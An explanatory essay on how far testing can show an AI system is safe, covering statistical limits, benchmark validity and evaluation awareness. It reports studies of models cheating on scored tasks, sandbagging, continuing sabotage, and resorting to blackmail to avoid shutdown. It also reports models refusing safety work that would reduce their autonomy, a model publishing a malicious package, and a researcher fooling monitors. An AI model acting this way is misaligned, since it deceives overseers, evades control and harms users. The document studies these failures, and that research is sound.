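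The reliability a developer can demonstrate depends on the system, the available evidence and the testing budget, so a few lines of code in a nuclear protection system and a vast air-traffic network will have different limits. Later writers have often cited the 1993 paper as proof of a fixed limit, for instance that nobody can demonstrate better than one failure in 10,000 demands, but Littlewood and Strigini rejected this reading in 2011.

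### Driverless cars

The best-known modern version of the argument is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND. In it, Kalra and Paddock asked how many miles autonomous vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Their benchmark was the 2013 American road death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. They imagined a test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

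| What the test should show about deaths, with 95 percent confidence | Miles | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human one, if no deaths occur | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| The rate itself, to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| The rate is 20 percent better than the human one (80 percent chance of detecting this) | 11 billion | about 500 years |

The top row uses the 3/n rule again, dividing 3 by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to get 275 million miles. The figures in the other rows are larger because measuring a rate, or comparing two rates, requires observing a fair number of the events the safeguards are meant to prevent. Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent requires about 96 deaths, which take longer to observe when the cars are safer.

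Testing can show whether a system often has minor failures well before it can show whether it occasionally has a terrible one. A self-driving fleet would have to drive 1.6 million miles without a crash to show that its rate of reported crashes is no higher than the human rate. That distance is feasible, since Google's fleet had already driven 1.3 million miles by 2015, though with 11 crashes.

On a mailing list for safety engineers in December 2025, a critic called the 400-year figure silly because it assumes only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that the RAND calculation is about whether to allow mass use in the first place, and that a developer who needs a mass fleet to answer that question has already exposed the public to the risk. The critic is right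 about how fast evidence can accumulate, but most of it would arrive too late for the decision. A chatbot's developer can likewise collect a billion conversations quickly, but only after release.

Strigini also conceded that the calculation assumes the car and the way people use it stay the same, which is normally wrong. He defended the calculation as a best case, since a company's claim that fails even when every mile counts as relevant evidence will also fail under more realistic conditions.

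### Where AI breaks the assumptions

The 3/n rule needs independent tests that resemble real use. Tests of language models often fall short on both counts.

Test sets tend to contain many similar prompts. Suppose a developer writes 100 harmful requests and rewords each one 100 times. If the rewordings of a request all pass or all fail together, the 10,000 tests contain only 100 independent ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.03 percent to 3 percent. Usually the results within a group are less closely related, and statisticians estimate an effective sample size. For n tests in groups of m, this is roughly n/(1 + (m − 1)r), where r measures how closely results within a group agree, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With groups of 100 and r at 0.5, the 10,000 tests are equivalent to about 200 independent ones, and error bars are about seven times wider than if all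 the tests were treated as independent. Readers can't make this correction if a company reports only the number of prompts.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that when test results are correlated, a system that runs without failure sometimes deserves less confidence than one that fails a few times. This is probably because an unbroken run may be the same success repeated many times, whereas a few failures suggest that the tests are varied enough to reveal faults. Salako and Zhao also found cases in which treating correlated tests as independent does not overstate how much confidence the record justifies.

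Use changes after release, too. Suppose that one conversation in ten turns out to be of a kind absent from the tests, and that one in 100 of these goes wrong. Over a billion conversations this makes a million failures, more than three times the supposed upper limit of 300,000. The arithmetic behind that limit was correct, but it applied to a different population of conversations. (A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test creates the same gap even if users behave exactly as expected.)

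Attackers are the hardest case because they can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If a filter stops 99.9 percent of harmful requests, p is 0.001, and an attacker has a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once in 1,000 attempts. A simple program can send that many requests unattended.

Under the 3/n rule, testers who see n clean tests can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. If the rate is that high, an attacker who makes n similar attempts has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. To show with the same confidence that the attacker's chance is below 5 percent, testers need about 60 clean tests for every attempt the attacker will make.

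Real attackers may do better or worse than the formula predicts. A developer can close an account after a few suspicious requests, and an attacker who keeps repeating one failed trick gains little. But attackers also learn from each refusal, which raises p, and they look for the input the safeguard handles worst, whereas a random sample measures how it does on average. A disguise might work every time but appear in only one in a million of the requests testers might write. A set of 10,000 tests would have about a 1 percent chance of including it, but other attackers could use it as soon as someone published it.

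### Forecasting from near misses

A report of zero failures omits how close the model came to failing. Language models generate text partly at random, so a request that the model refuses 99 times may succeed on the hundredth, and some requests come closer to succeeding than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these near misses to predict failures that have not happened yet. Most of the team worked at Anthropic.

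Researchers measure each request's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the unwanted output. Even when this chance is tiny, they can compute it for a particular dangerous answer without waiting for that answer to appear, because the model calculates a probability for each word it might produce. They then track how the highest probability grows as they include more requests. The logarithm of that probability tends to shrink towards zero following a power law.

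Suppose the riskiest request in a typical 100 gets past the safeguards once in 100 million tries, and the riskiest in 1,000 does so once in 10,000. As the number of requests grew tenfold, the number of zeros in the odds halved, from eight to four. If the pattern continues, the riskiest request in 10,000 will get through once in 100 tries, and the riskiest in 100,000 once in ten. A developer who had sent 1,000 requests and seen no failure would have good reason to expect trouble at 100,000.

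Jones and colleagues fit this curve to only the ten riskiest requests in the sample, because typical requests are little help in predicting the extremes. They tested the method on requests for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the risk of the riskiest request among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 percent of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. The method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the requests. This is an improvement for safety, because underestimates make a system look safer than it is.

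Those experiments mostly measured the chance of one exact sentence or keyword. In a smaller, more realistic experiment, the team sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, and checked whether a telltale word appeared anywhere. In 75 percent of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest request would work more than half the time. The researchers also found that the overall risk can be high even when no single request works reliably, because many small chances add up.

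This is probably the most useful reply to the 3/n problem for language models, because it gets more information from each test. But it assumes that requests after release come from the same source as the test requests, that attackers do not adapt, and that the ten riskiest requests in a small sample show the shape of the extreme tail. A new way of disguising harmful requests would violate all three assumptions. The longest forecasts covered a thousandfold increase or slightly more in the number of requests, while going from 1,000 tests to a billion conversations is a millionfold increase. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at that scale, but checking this would require generating the billions of answers that the method is meant to make unnecessary.

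### Cautious priors

Another reply is to accept that prior belief matters and try to stop people from abusing it. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the prior beliefs they are prepared to defend. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives the example of being 80 percent confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. Countless priors fit that statement, and the method uses whichever one leads to the most pessimistic conclusion.

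Suppose the assessor wants to be 95 percent confident in a weaker claim, that the failure rate is below one in 100. The most pessimistic prior puts 80 percent of the probability at exactly one in 1,000 and the other 20 percent just above one in 100. Each clean test slightly favours the lower rate, and confidence reaches 95 percent after 173 clean tests. The 3/n rule, which uses no prior, requires about 300.

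But if the assessor wants more confidence in the original claim of one in 1,000, no number of clean tests will provide it on this information alone. The most pessimistic prior now puts the remaining 20 percent of probability just above one in 1,000, where clean tests cannot distinguish it from the other 80 percent, so confidence stays at 80 percent. Assessors can raise it only by defending some further belief about the system.

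How much testing the method saves depends on the assessor's prior confidence. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) reports that, for driverless cars, fairly high prior confidence could bring the required mileage down to a feasible level. But Salako and Zhao show that without enough prior confidence, testing can be futile, and good results eventually lower the assessor's confidence that the system is reliable enough. They also find that each failure during the test greatly increases the amount of further testing needed.

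A frontier model has neither a design specification nor years of service behind it, so it is hard to say what the initial 80 percent would be based on. A developer using conservative Bayesian inference would at least have to state the number and defend it.

### Releasing in stages

If testing before release cannot show that a system is safe, a developer can let a small number of people use it, watch closely, and expand only while things go well. Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot studies for this reason, along with regulations that change as evidence comes in. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a formal version called confidence bootstrapping. Conservative Bayesian inference gives a lower bound on the chance of operating without failure in the next period, and safe operation in that period tightens the bound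 for the following one.

Gradual expansion is attractive because, under the 3/n rule, the clean record so far limits the expected number of failures at the next stage. After 10,000 clean conversations, the expected number of failures in the next 10,000 is at most about three, with 95 percent confidence. If those are clean too, the developer can allow another 20,000 with the same limit on expected failures, then 40,000, and 17 doublings bring the total past a billion.

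A clean run through all 17 stages is unlikely, though. For Littlewood and Strigini's observer with no prior knowledge, each stage has an even chance of passing without a failure, so the chance of passing all 17 is about one in 131,000. A real developer would know more than that observer, but should still expect some failures during a staged release. Staging makes those failures likely to come a few at a time, while the developer can still stop the release.

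A clean record shows only that no one noticed a failure. If monitoring catches one failure in ten, the record provides a tenth of the evidence it appears to, and misuse that looks like ordinary work may never be noticed. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability (the chance that a given query produces the unwanted behavior) in live traffic, which could give warning before a failure occurs. Because the data would come from real users, this would also reduce the problem of use changing over time.

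Updates are a further problem because a fix for one failure can introduce another, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much damage a bad fix can do. Strictly speaking, every change to the model resets n to zero. Researchers on driverless cars have worked out how to carry over some confidence from the old version, but the 2026 paper notes that one such result assumes the change was an improvement. Whether a change improved a language model is one of the things its developer needs to test.

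Staged release works best for failures that are small, visible and reversible, such as a chatbot giving bad refund advice. If a single failure could help someone release a pathogen, a stage that allows for three expected failures is too large, and the developer needs evidence other than a clean record before giving anyone access.

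## Whether safety tests measure what they claim to measure

Running more tests makes a measured failure rate more precise, but it does not help if the tests measure the wrong thing. Psychologists have long had this problem because they cannot observe a trait such as extraversion directly. Instead, they ask people questions and check whether those who score high also behave more sociably in daily life. A test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures the property its designers say it measures.

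Harmlessness is a trait that cannot be measured directly. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), which applies psychologists' methods to AI, calls such a trait a construct and distinguishes it from a criterion, which can be measured directly. A model's accuracy on the questions in a particular algebra textbook is a criterion, and mathematical reasoning is a construct. If a model does well on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, that is reasonable evidence that it can also answer the textbook questions. It is much weaker evidence that the model reasons as well as a human expert, because human reasoning also includes common sense and adaptability, which the contest hardly tests.

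Validity depends on both the test and the claim someone draws from it. The same results may be poor evidence that a model is harmless but good evidence for a narrower claim. Salaudeen and colleagues sort the possible problems into five forms of validity, and the table shows how each applies to a test that counts how often a model refuses harmful requests.

| Form of validity | Question for a refusal test |
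|---|---|
| Content | Do the requests cover the kinds of harm that matter? |
| Criterion | Does the score agree with a trusted measure, or predict later behaviour? |
| Construct | Does the score reflect all of harmlessness, and nothing else? |
| External | Does the result hold for other users, languages and tools? |
| Consequential | What happens once people start to rely on the score? |

People rely on benchmark scores. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, for example, refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk. A developer that trains its model towards a badly chosen benchmark may raise the score without making the model safer.

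Suppose a company announces that its new model is safe to release because it gave safe answers to 97 percent of 1,000 harmful requests. This conclusion depends on four inferences, each of which needs its own evidence. The company has inferred a score from the answers, harmlessness from the score, good behaviour in use from harmlessness, and low risk from good behaviour.

### From answers to a score

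Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026), a set of recommendations, begins by acknowledging that a "safer" model is one that scored better on tests somebody built. Companies increasingly use another AI model to decide which answers in these tests are safe. According to Business Standard's summary of the post, AI graders may overlook harmful information, favour longer answers or prefer models from their own developer. A grader may pass an answer because it includes a warning, even if the answer also contains the dangerous instructions. Anthropic recommends checking AI graders against human experts.

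Scores also shift with test design choices that look trivial. *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* (Ryan) reports the company's warning that results can change with the order of the answer options, or with a switch from multiple-choice to open questions. *What Did We Actually Measure* (Batalis, 2026) notes that many people who cannot name the capital of Laos could pick it out from London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane. Both questions test knowledge, but recognising an answer is easier than recalling it.

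The number of attempts a model gets can matter even more. According to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of a model's ability to do AI research, but later recalculated it to allow several attempts at each task and got about 0.72. The higher score is probably the better guide to the danger, since people can often try again and keep the best result.

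The questions in a test may be faulty. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of 500 programming problems with automatic tests that decide whether a solution works. The company examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 percent of them (about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the whole set) had tests that reject correct solutions. A model that scores well above 84 percent may therefore have guessed what the tests required, or remembered it, since OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. SWE-bench Verified measures coding skill, but faulty scoring in a safety test can likewise make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

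### From a score to harmlessness

Even an accurate refusal rate may reflect something other than harmlessness. Consider a hypothetical test of 100 messages about suicide, where 40 ask for a method and 60 come from people who are in distress or worried about a relative. Model A refuses to discuss the subject. Model B withholds the method and directs the writer to help in 38 of the 40 cases. It also gives a suitable answer to 55 of the other 60 messages.

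| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds the method | 40 of 40 (100%) | 38 of 40 (95%) |
| Answers the other messages suitably | 0 of 60 (0%) | 55 of 60 (92%) |
| Responds suitably overall | at most 40% | 93% |

A developer that counted only refusals would prefer Model A. Even its 40 percent overstates its performance, because Anthropic regards a refusal to engage with a user in crisis as a failure in itself. Anthropic recommends measuring both how often a model helps with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. In *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, it gives similar advice to applicants for its research grants.

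Model A gave nobody a method but refused 60 people who needed an answer, while Model B gave two people a method. No test can settle how many unhelpful refusals are as bad as one dangerous answer, so a developer that reports both rates also has to state how it weighs them.

Chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently do not refer people to help, according to *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), a report for TIME. *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions* (Voss, 2026) describes the same pattern in a study by the data company Scale AI. The 35 percent is a share of test conversations, not of chatbots as the headline wrongly states. The failure was most pronounced in longer conversations, where models fell back on sympathetic language. Many of these conversations would have scored well on a test of empathy or of recognising a crisis.

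Other safety scores, such as those on the TruthfulQA benchmark mentioned earlier, mostly track general capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) measured this correlation by combining each model's results on ordinary capability tests into a single number and calculating how closely scores on each safety benchmark followed it. Psychologists would say that a safety benchmark that closely tracks capability lacks discriminant validity, because it does not separate two traits that should be distinct.

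The scores are still meaningful despite the correlation, because a model that knows more may really repeat fewer misconceptions, which benefits its users whatever the reason. But a higher score is poor evidence that the developer's safety work achieved anything. Anthropic's post addresses this by separating tests of how a model behaves from tests of whether a particular intervention changed its behaviour. To test an intervention, a developer could compare the same model before and after one round of safety training, since its general capability should be about the same.

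### From harmlessness to behaviour in use

A test that sends one message and grades one answer can miss harm that develops gradually. Anthropic gives the example of a user working towards a romance scam who claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question looks harmless, but together they show that the user intends to target vulnerable people. Anthropic therefore has another AI model play the user and reply to each of the tested model's answers. The tested model fails if it gives an unsuitable answer at any point.

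If a model had an independent 2 percent chance of a bad answer at every turn, it would pass 98 percent of single-message tests but give at least one bad answer in about a third of 20-turn conversations. The failure rate could be higher in real conversations, because a manipulative user builds on earlier answers. The simulated user in a multi-turn test also has to be realistic. If it gives up sooner than a real scammer would, the model will still look safer than it is.

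### Describing an action and taking it

The gap between test and use is wider for AI agents, which can browse the web, edit files or send messages. An agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the software that feeds the model information, prompts it to plan and turns its output into actions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that a common kind of safety test provides little evidence about how safe agents are. These tests describe a situation in a few sentences and ask the model what it would do, or which action is right. In one item, the model is a babysitter who can either keep a child safe and entertained or expose the child to something lethal. Answering correctly shows that the model can tell which option people approve of.

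Treating a model's questionnaire answer as evidence about an agent assumes that answers from the bare model carry over to the same model in a scaffold, and that behaviour carries over from one real situation to another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concentrate on the first assumption and give an example of how much the scaffold changes. A questionnaire might tell a model that it works at an AI company, that a version with more safety training will replace it tomorrow, and that it has the chance to copy itself in secret, then ask whether it would. A real agent would instead receive lunch plans, a fire safety policy, a list of files and a cheerful email about tomorrow's update. Nobody would spell out the dilemma or offer two options. The agent would have to work out what the email meant, and it could respond with a long series of small steps that each looked innocent. It would also see the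 result of every step, adjust its plan and keep notes in memory, none of which happens when a model answers one question.

The best evidence comes from comparing the same model with and without a scaffold. Andriushchenko and colleagues, cited by Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, found that models that usually refuse harmful requests often carried them out as agents, even without a jailbreak. After MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a misaligned model on human ratings, it behaved well in chat tests but not in agent tasks.

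Some of the other evidence is less relevant to whether safety questionnaires predict how models behave. A scaffold raised one model's success at a number puzzle from about 7 to as much as 74 percent. This shows that scaffolds make models more capable, but a safety questionnaire is about what a model tends to do. Lynch and colleagues found that agents resorted to blackmail in up to 96 percent of cases to avoid being shut down, but this does not show whether a questionnaire would have predicted the blackmail.

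Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that the evidence is preliminary and the question still open. Their criticism does not apply to capability tests, or to questionnaires that only check whether a model can predict people's moral judgements. It is also weaker against tests of ordinary chatbots, because a chatbot acts by writing text, for example when it answers someone in crisis.

The argument shows that good answers are weak evidence that an agent is safe, because a dangerous agent could give them too. A model that chose to endanger the child would still deserve a closer look. Researchers could measure how informative the answers are by giving a range of models both a questionnaire and a set of agent tasks, and checking whether the two rank the models alike. Testing agents directly is better, but results from one scaffold may not hold in another, and customers can put a model into scaffolds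 that its developer has never seen.

### From behaviour to risk

A developer may know how a model behaves and still not know how much harm would follow. Tests for biological weapons risk illustrate this problem. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, found that closed questions with automatic grading made up around 40 percent of Anthropic's tests in this area, 50 percent of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's. Epoch AI points out that only these tests allow easy numerical comparisons between companies and over time. But answering such questions is very different from doing laboratory work. Batalis notes that even a model that can find errors planted in a published lab protocol may not be able to help someone whose experiment has failed.

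Exercises with human participants come closer to real use. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes the results of one such exercise from Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos 5.2. Of 16 participants in a scenario about bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, 13 said they could not have finished the task within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for another Anthropic model, Opus 5.5. Yet no submission scored more than three out of ten for feasibility.

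Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached its second threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz agrees, but asks what higher score would have changed that conclusion. Without a stated number, scores can rise with every model and no result will clearly contradict the same conclusion. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues more broadly that companies usually do not explain why their results indicate safety, even though the models' scores often look high.

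The explanation becomes harder to give once a test saturates, meaning that nearly every new model gets close to full marks. If two models score 198 and 199 out of 200, the difference is a single question and could easily be luck. On a test of good behaviour, saturation hides whatever differences remain. On a test of dangerous skills it undermines the inability argument, because a model with full marks might be barely able to do the tasks or far beyond them. (Anthropic resorted to surveying its own staff after some of its tests saturated.)

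Adding harder cases can make a test informative again. In August 2026 Transluce, a research organisation, published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations between 77 model variants and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Newer models responded much better than older ones to users in obvious crisis but still sometimes struggled with less clear-cut cases, such as creative writing and roleplay about suicide. New models would increasingly score well on a test limited to obvious crises, and the test would miss the problems that remain.

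### Checking tests against real use

Salaudeen and colleagues cite research showing that new training methods that improve scores on several benchmarks tend to improve performance on new, real-world tasks too. But the models described earlier, which researchers tuned to sound warm, made many more errors while their benchmark scores barely moved. Those benchmarks evidently did not cover what the tuning had changed.

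Transluce tried to avoid this problem by basing its simulations on real use. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised information about how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about their mental health. Transluce also used privileged access from those companies and Google DeepMind to study how the programming interfaces that most evaluators test differ from the apps that most people use. This work should make the test more realistic, but finding out whether it predicts behaviour requires comparing its results with what models do in real conversations.

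OpenAI has made such a comparison for a different kind of behaviour. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by its researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen. They tested whether six models respect warnings, and compared the results with similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse on the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. But according to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use.

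The test therefore did poorly at predicting how often a model would ignore a warning, but was fairly useful for predicting which models would do so less often. That may be enough to choose between two versions of a model, but not to support a claim that failures are rarer than one in 1,000. A developer also cannot correct the scores by adding a fixed amount, because the gap for one model was more than three times the gap for another.

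Six models are also very few for judging a ranking, and Hsu and Arnesen matched the test cases to real ones only approximately. More capable models might do better in both settings for reasons unrelated to this test. Ren and colleagues found the same problem with safety benchmarks.

OpenAI also tests models by having different ones continue real, anonymised conversations from the same point. If the task involves tools, another model simulates the tools' responses, using a snapshot of the files and a record of the original session. This covers more of the variety of real work than an invented test does. But the company has to keep checking the results against live use, because a capable model can tell from inconsistencies in the simulated responses that the setting is artificial.

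## Testing models that can recognise a test

Capable models can often recognise that they are probably being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. "Recognise" here means that a model's writing or internal activity differs between tests and ordinary use, in ways that could change what it does. It does not imply consciousness. More realistic simulations solve only part of the problem.

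Most test errors are unrelated to how safe the model is. A badly worded question affects safe and dangerous models alike, and testers who find it can correct for it. Evaluation awareness is harder to correct for because the size of the error depends on how safe the model is, which is what testers are trying to measure. Recognising the test doesn't change the result for a model that behaves well everywhere, but it allows a model to pass if it misbehaves only when it expects to get away with it.

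Anthropic produced this effect in an experiment that Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, his commentary on the company's August 2026 report. The company trained an early version of its model Claude Opus 4.8 to chase high scores by any means, including cheating, and gave it programming tasks. When the researchers presented the exercise as a test for cheating, the model cheated significantly less, and it often reasoned that not cheating was the desired behaviour in this test. The same announcement made no significant difference to the version from before this training, so it improved the results only of the model trained to chase scores. Because Anthropic deliberately trained the model to behave this way, the experiment shows that the effect can happen but not how common it is.

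### What a clean result is worth

Bayes' rule gives the chance that a model is misaligned even though it passed a test. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 models, or 5 percent, are seriously misaligned, meaning that they pursue ends or use means that nobody intended, and that a well-aligned model never fails the test. If the test catches 90 percent of the misaligned models, it removes 45 of them and leaves five among the 955 that pass. A model that passes then has a 5/955 chance of being misaligned, or about 0.5 percent. If the test catches only 30 percent, it leaves 35 among the 985 that pass, and the chance is about 3.6 percent.

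In general, if p is the probability of misalignment before the test and d is the share of misaligned models that the test catches, the probability after a clean result is

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

A developer has one model, not 1,000, so p is how likely misalignment seemed before the test. Both tests produce the same report, "no misalignment found", but that result cuts the probability of misalignment by a factor of ten in one test and barely changes it in the other.

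Running more tests helps only if they miss different models. Ten independent tests that each catch 30 percent of the 50 misaligned models would together miss one or two, and the probability would fall to about 0.15 percent. But if all the tests share a style that the same 35 models recognise, the probability stays at 3.6 percent however many tests the developer runs.

Testing also changes what kind of misalignment is left. Suppose that 40 of the 50 models are careless and ten are careful, and that the test catches 39 of the careless ones but only one of the careful ones. It has caught 80 percent overall, but nine of the ten models it missed are careful, and more tests of the same kind will find few of them.

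The value of clean results as evidence therefore depends on d, which researchers cannot learn from those results. They have to estimate it by other means, such as planting a fault to see if auditors find it, or looking for signs that a model behaves differently when it suspects a test.

### Fewer covert actions, more awareness

The best-known attempt to separate real improvement from test recognition comes from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Bronson Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason about a set of rules against covert action before they act. An action counts as covert if the model hides or misrepresents something that matters, such as a rule it has broken or work it has done badly on purpose.

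The researchers then ran 26 tests that differed from the training material. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini. But the trained models also mentioned more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test, so they may mainly have learned to spot tests.

To find out whether this mattered, the team edited the models' reasoning, removing remarks about a test from some transcripts and adding them to others, and let the models continue from there. The models took fewer covert actions with such remarks in their reasoning than without them. The team could not rule out that awareness of being tested explained part of the improvement.

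This is good evidence that awareness affects behaviour, though it does not show how much of the roughly thirtyfold drop is due to awareness. It also suggests a risk in training, because a developer that rewards good behaviour in test-like situations can't easily control whether the model learns "do not act covertly" or "do not act covertly in situations like this one".

### Would a model sabotage safety research?

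The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tried to build tests that are harder for models to recognise. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave models the role of research assistant inside an AI company. Each task was to change or monitor an AI model's behaviour, sometimes the assistant's own, and offered ways to do the work badly on purpose. A second AI model wrote the user's messages and the tool results, inside software that imitated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant.

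The team tested GPT-5 and three Anthropic models, including a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and found no sabotage. An automatic grader flagged some transcripts, but people who checked a sample found only false alarms. Two of the Anthropic models often refused safety work openly, for instance when it would have reduced models' autonomy.

When the task was ordinary programming, models could hardly tell simulated sessions from AISI's own real ones, and the best model was right 62 percent of the time. On the sabotage tasks, models could still tell the difference. Since the software was the same, they must have recognised the test from the task itself.

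Souly and colleagues argue that a model recognising a test may not invalidate the results. If a real request to make a model less attached to its own survival also looked like a test, the model might respond to both in the same way. This is plausible, but companies probably don't yet give models many such tasks, so there is little real behaviour to compare with the test results.

The study also shows why how often a model mentions testing is a poor measure of its awareness of being tested. When it reasoned before acting, the pre-release Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 17.1 percent of cases, compared with 36.3 percent for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5. Yet when the researchers asked directly, Opus 4.5 was slightly better than Sonnet 4.5 at identifying the sabotage tests.

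UK AISI later expanded the suite to 297 scenarios and tested four newer Anthropic models. Its *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports that none of them sabotaged the work unprompted. If the 297 results were independent, the 3/n rule would put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 1 percent. They are not independent, because the scenarios combine a small number of elements, and even a valid limit would apply only to how the models behave in such tests.

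The institute also added a test that may catch more sabotage. It starts the model halfway through a task in which another model has already begun to sabotage the research, and records whether the model corrects the damage or continues the sabotage.

| Model | Share of cases in which it actively continued the sabotage |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3% |
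| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% |

Some of the inherited histories contained explicit reasoning about sabotage. In 65 percent of the cases where Mythos Preview continued one of these histories, its reasoning discussed the sabotage while the work it presented looked harmless. This happened in 5 to 8 percent of cases with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. UK AISI does not know why Mythos Preview differs so much.

In real work, a model will seldom take over a half-finished act of sabotage, so these figures do not estimate how often sabotage would happen. This could occur where several models share a task, and models that continue sabotage might also be more likely to start it, but researchers have not yet established that link. The result does show that four models with the same clean record can behave differently when the test puts them in a more tempting position.

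AISI is cautious about its conclusions because all the models it tested could reliably tell its scenarios from real use when asked, and because the suite covers a limited number of situations. Souly and colleagues had also noted that a model might sabotage research only when highly confident that nobody would catch it, or after some other trigger. A test that didn't create those conditions would miss the sabotage.

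### When cheating hides what a model can do

Recognising a test can also distort measurements of a model's ability. A model that sandbags, or underperforms on purpose, looks weaker than it is. If a model figures out how it is scored and exploits that, its result is harder to interpret, because evaluators don't know whether it could have done the task honestly.

In June 2026 METR (2026) ran into this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR's test uses over 100 programming tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR uses the model's success rates to calculate a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model completes 50% of the time. It detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard software. According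 to figures in R&D World, the time horizon estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted the attempts in which it detected cheating.

| How METR counts a cheating attempt | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| As a failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours (interval from 13 to 11,400) |
| As a success | Over 270 hours |

Counting cheating as failure underestimates a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success gives the model credit for exploiting loopholes that may not exist in real work. Leaving those attempts out avoids both errors but discards most of the evidence on some of the longest tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

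By the lowest estimate, Sol is about level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older model. By the highest, it can do tasks that take a person almost seven working weeks. A developer could not base an inability argument on this test, because the highest estimate is 24 times the lowest and the choice between them is partly a matter of convention.

A model can cheat in this way without having a secret plan. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* speculates that current models tend to seek apparent success, meaning that they try to look as if they have done well, sometimes sacrificing other aims to do so. This tendency would explain why a model exploits a scoring program. It could also explain why a model behaves well in a safety test, where good behaviour counts as success. If so, the test result is weak evidence of how the model would behave in situations where misbehaviour would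 look like success.

### What written reasoning has revealed

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This text, called the chain of thought, has been the best evidence of why a model did something, though it is not a full record of what happens inside the model. Apollo and OpenAI used it in their study to detect models' awareness of being tested, and AISI needed it to notice that Mythos Preview was presenting sabotage as ordinary work.

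The chain of thought also recorded a mistake that no outside observer could have inferred from the model's actions. A letter from Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress quotes Anthropic's account of an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package during an evaluation. The model had correctly worked out that this would be a real attack if its environment was real, but "nonetheless convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". This mistaken belief made its behaviour worse, whereas researchers usually worry that a model will behave better because it suspects a test. According to the letter, the earliest of Anthropic's incidents went undetected for about three months, so a readable chain of thought is of limited use if nobody reads it in time.

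An exercise described in METR's June progress report (2026) showed how much monitoring depends on this text. A METR researcher played a misaligned model and disabled or fooled existing monitors with modest effort. But monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have raised the alarm almost immediately. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do what the researcher did. This is reassuring as long as a model has to plan in writing.

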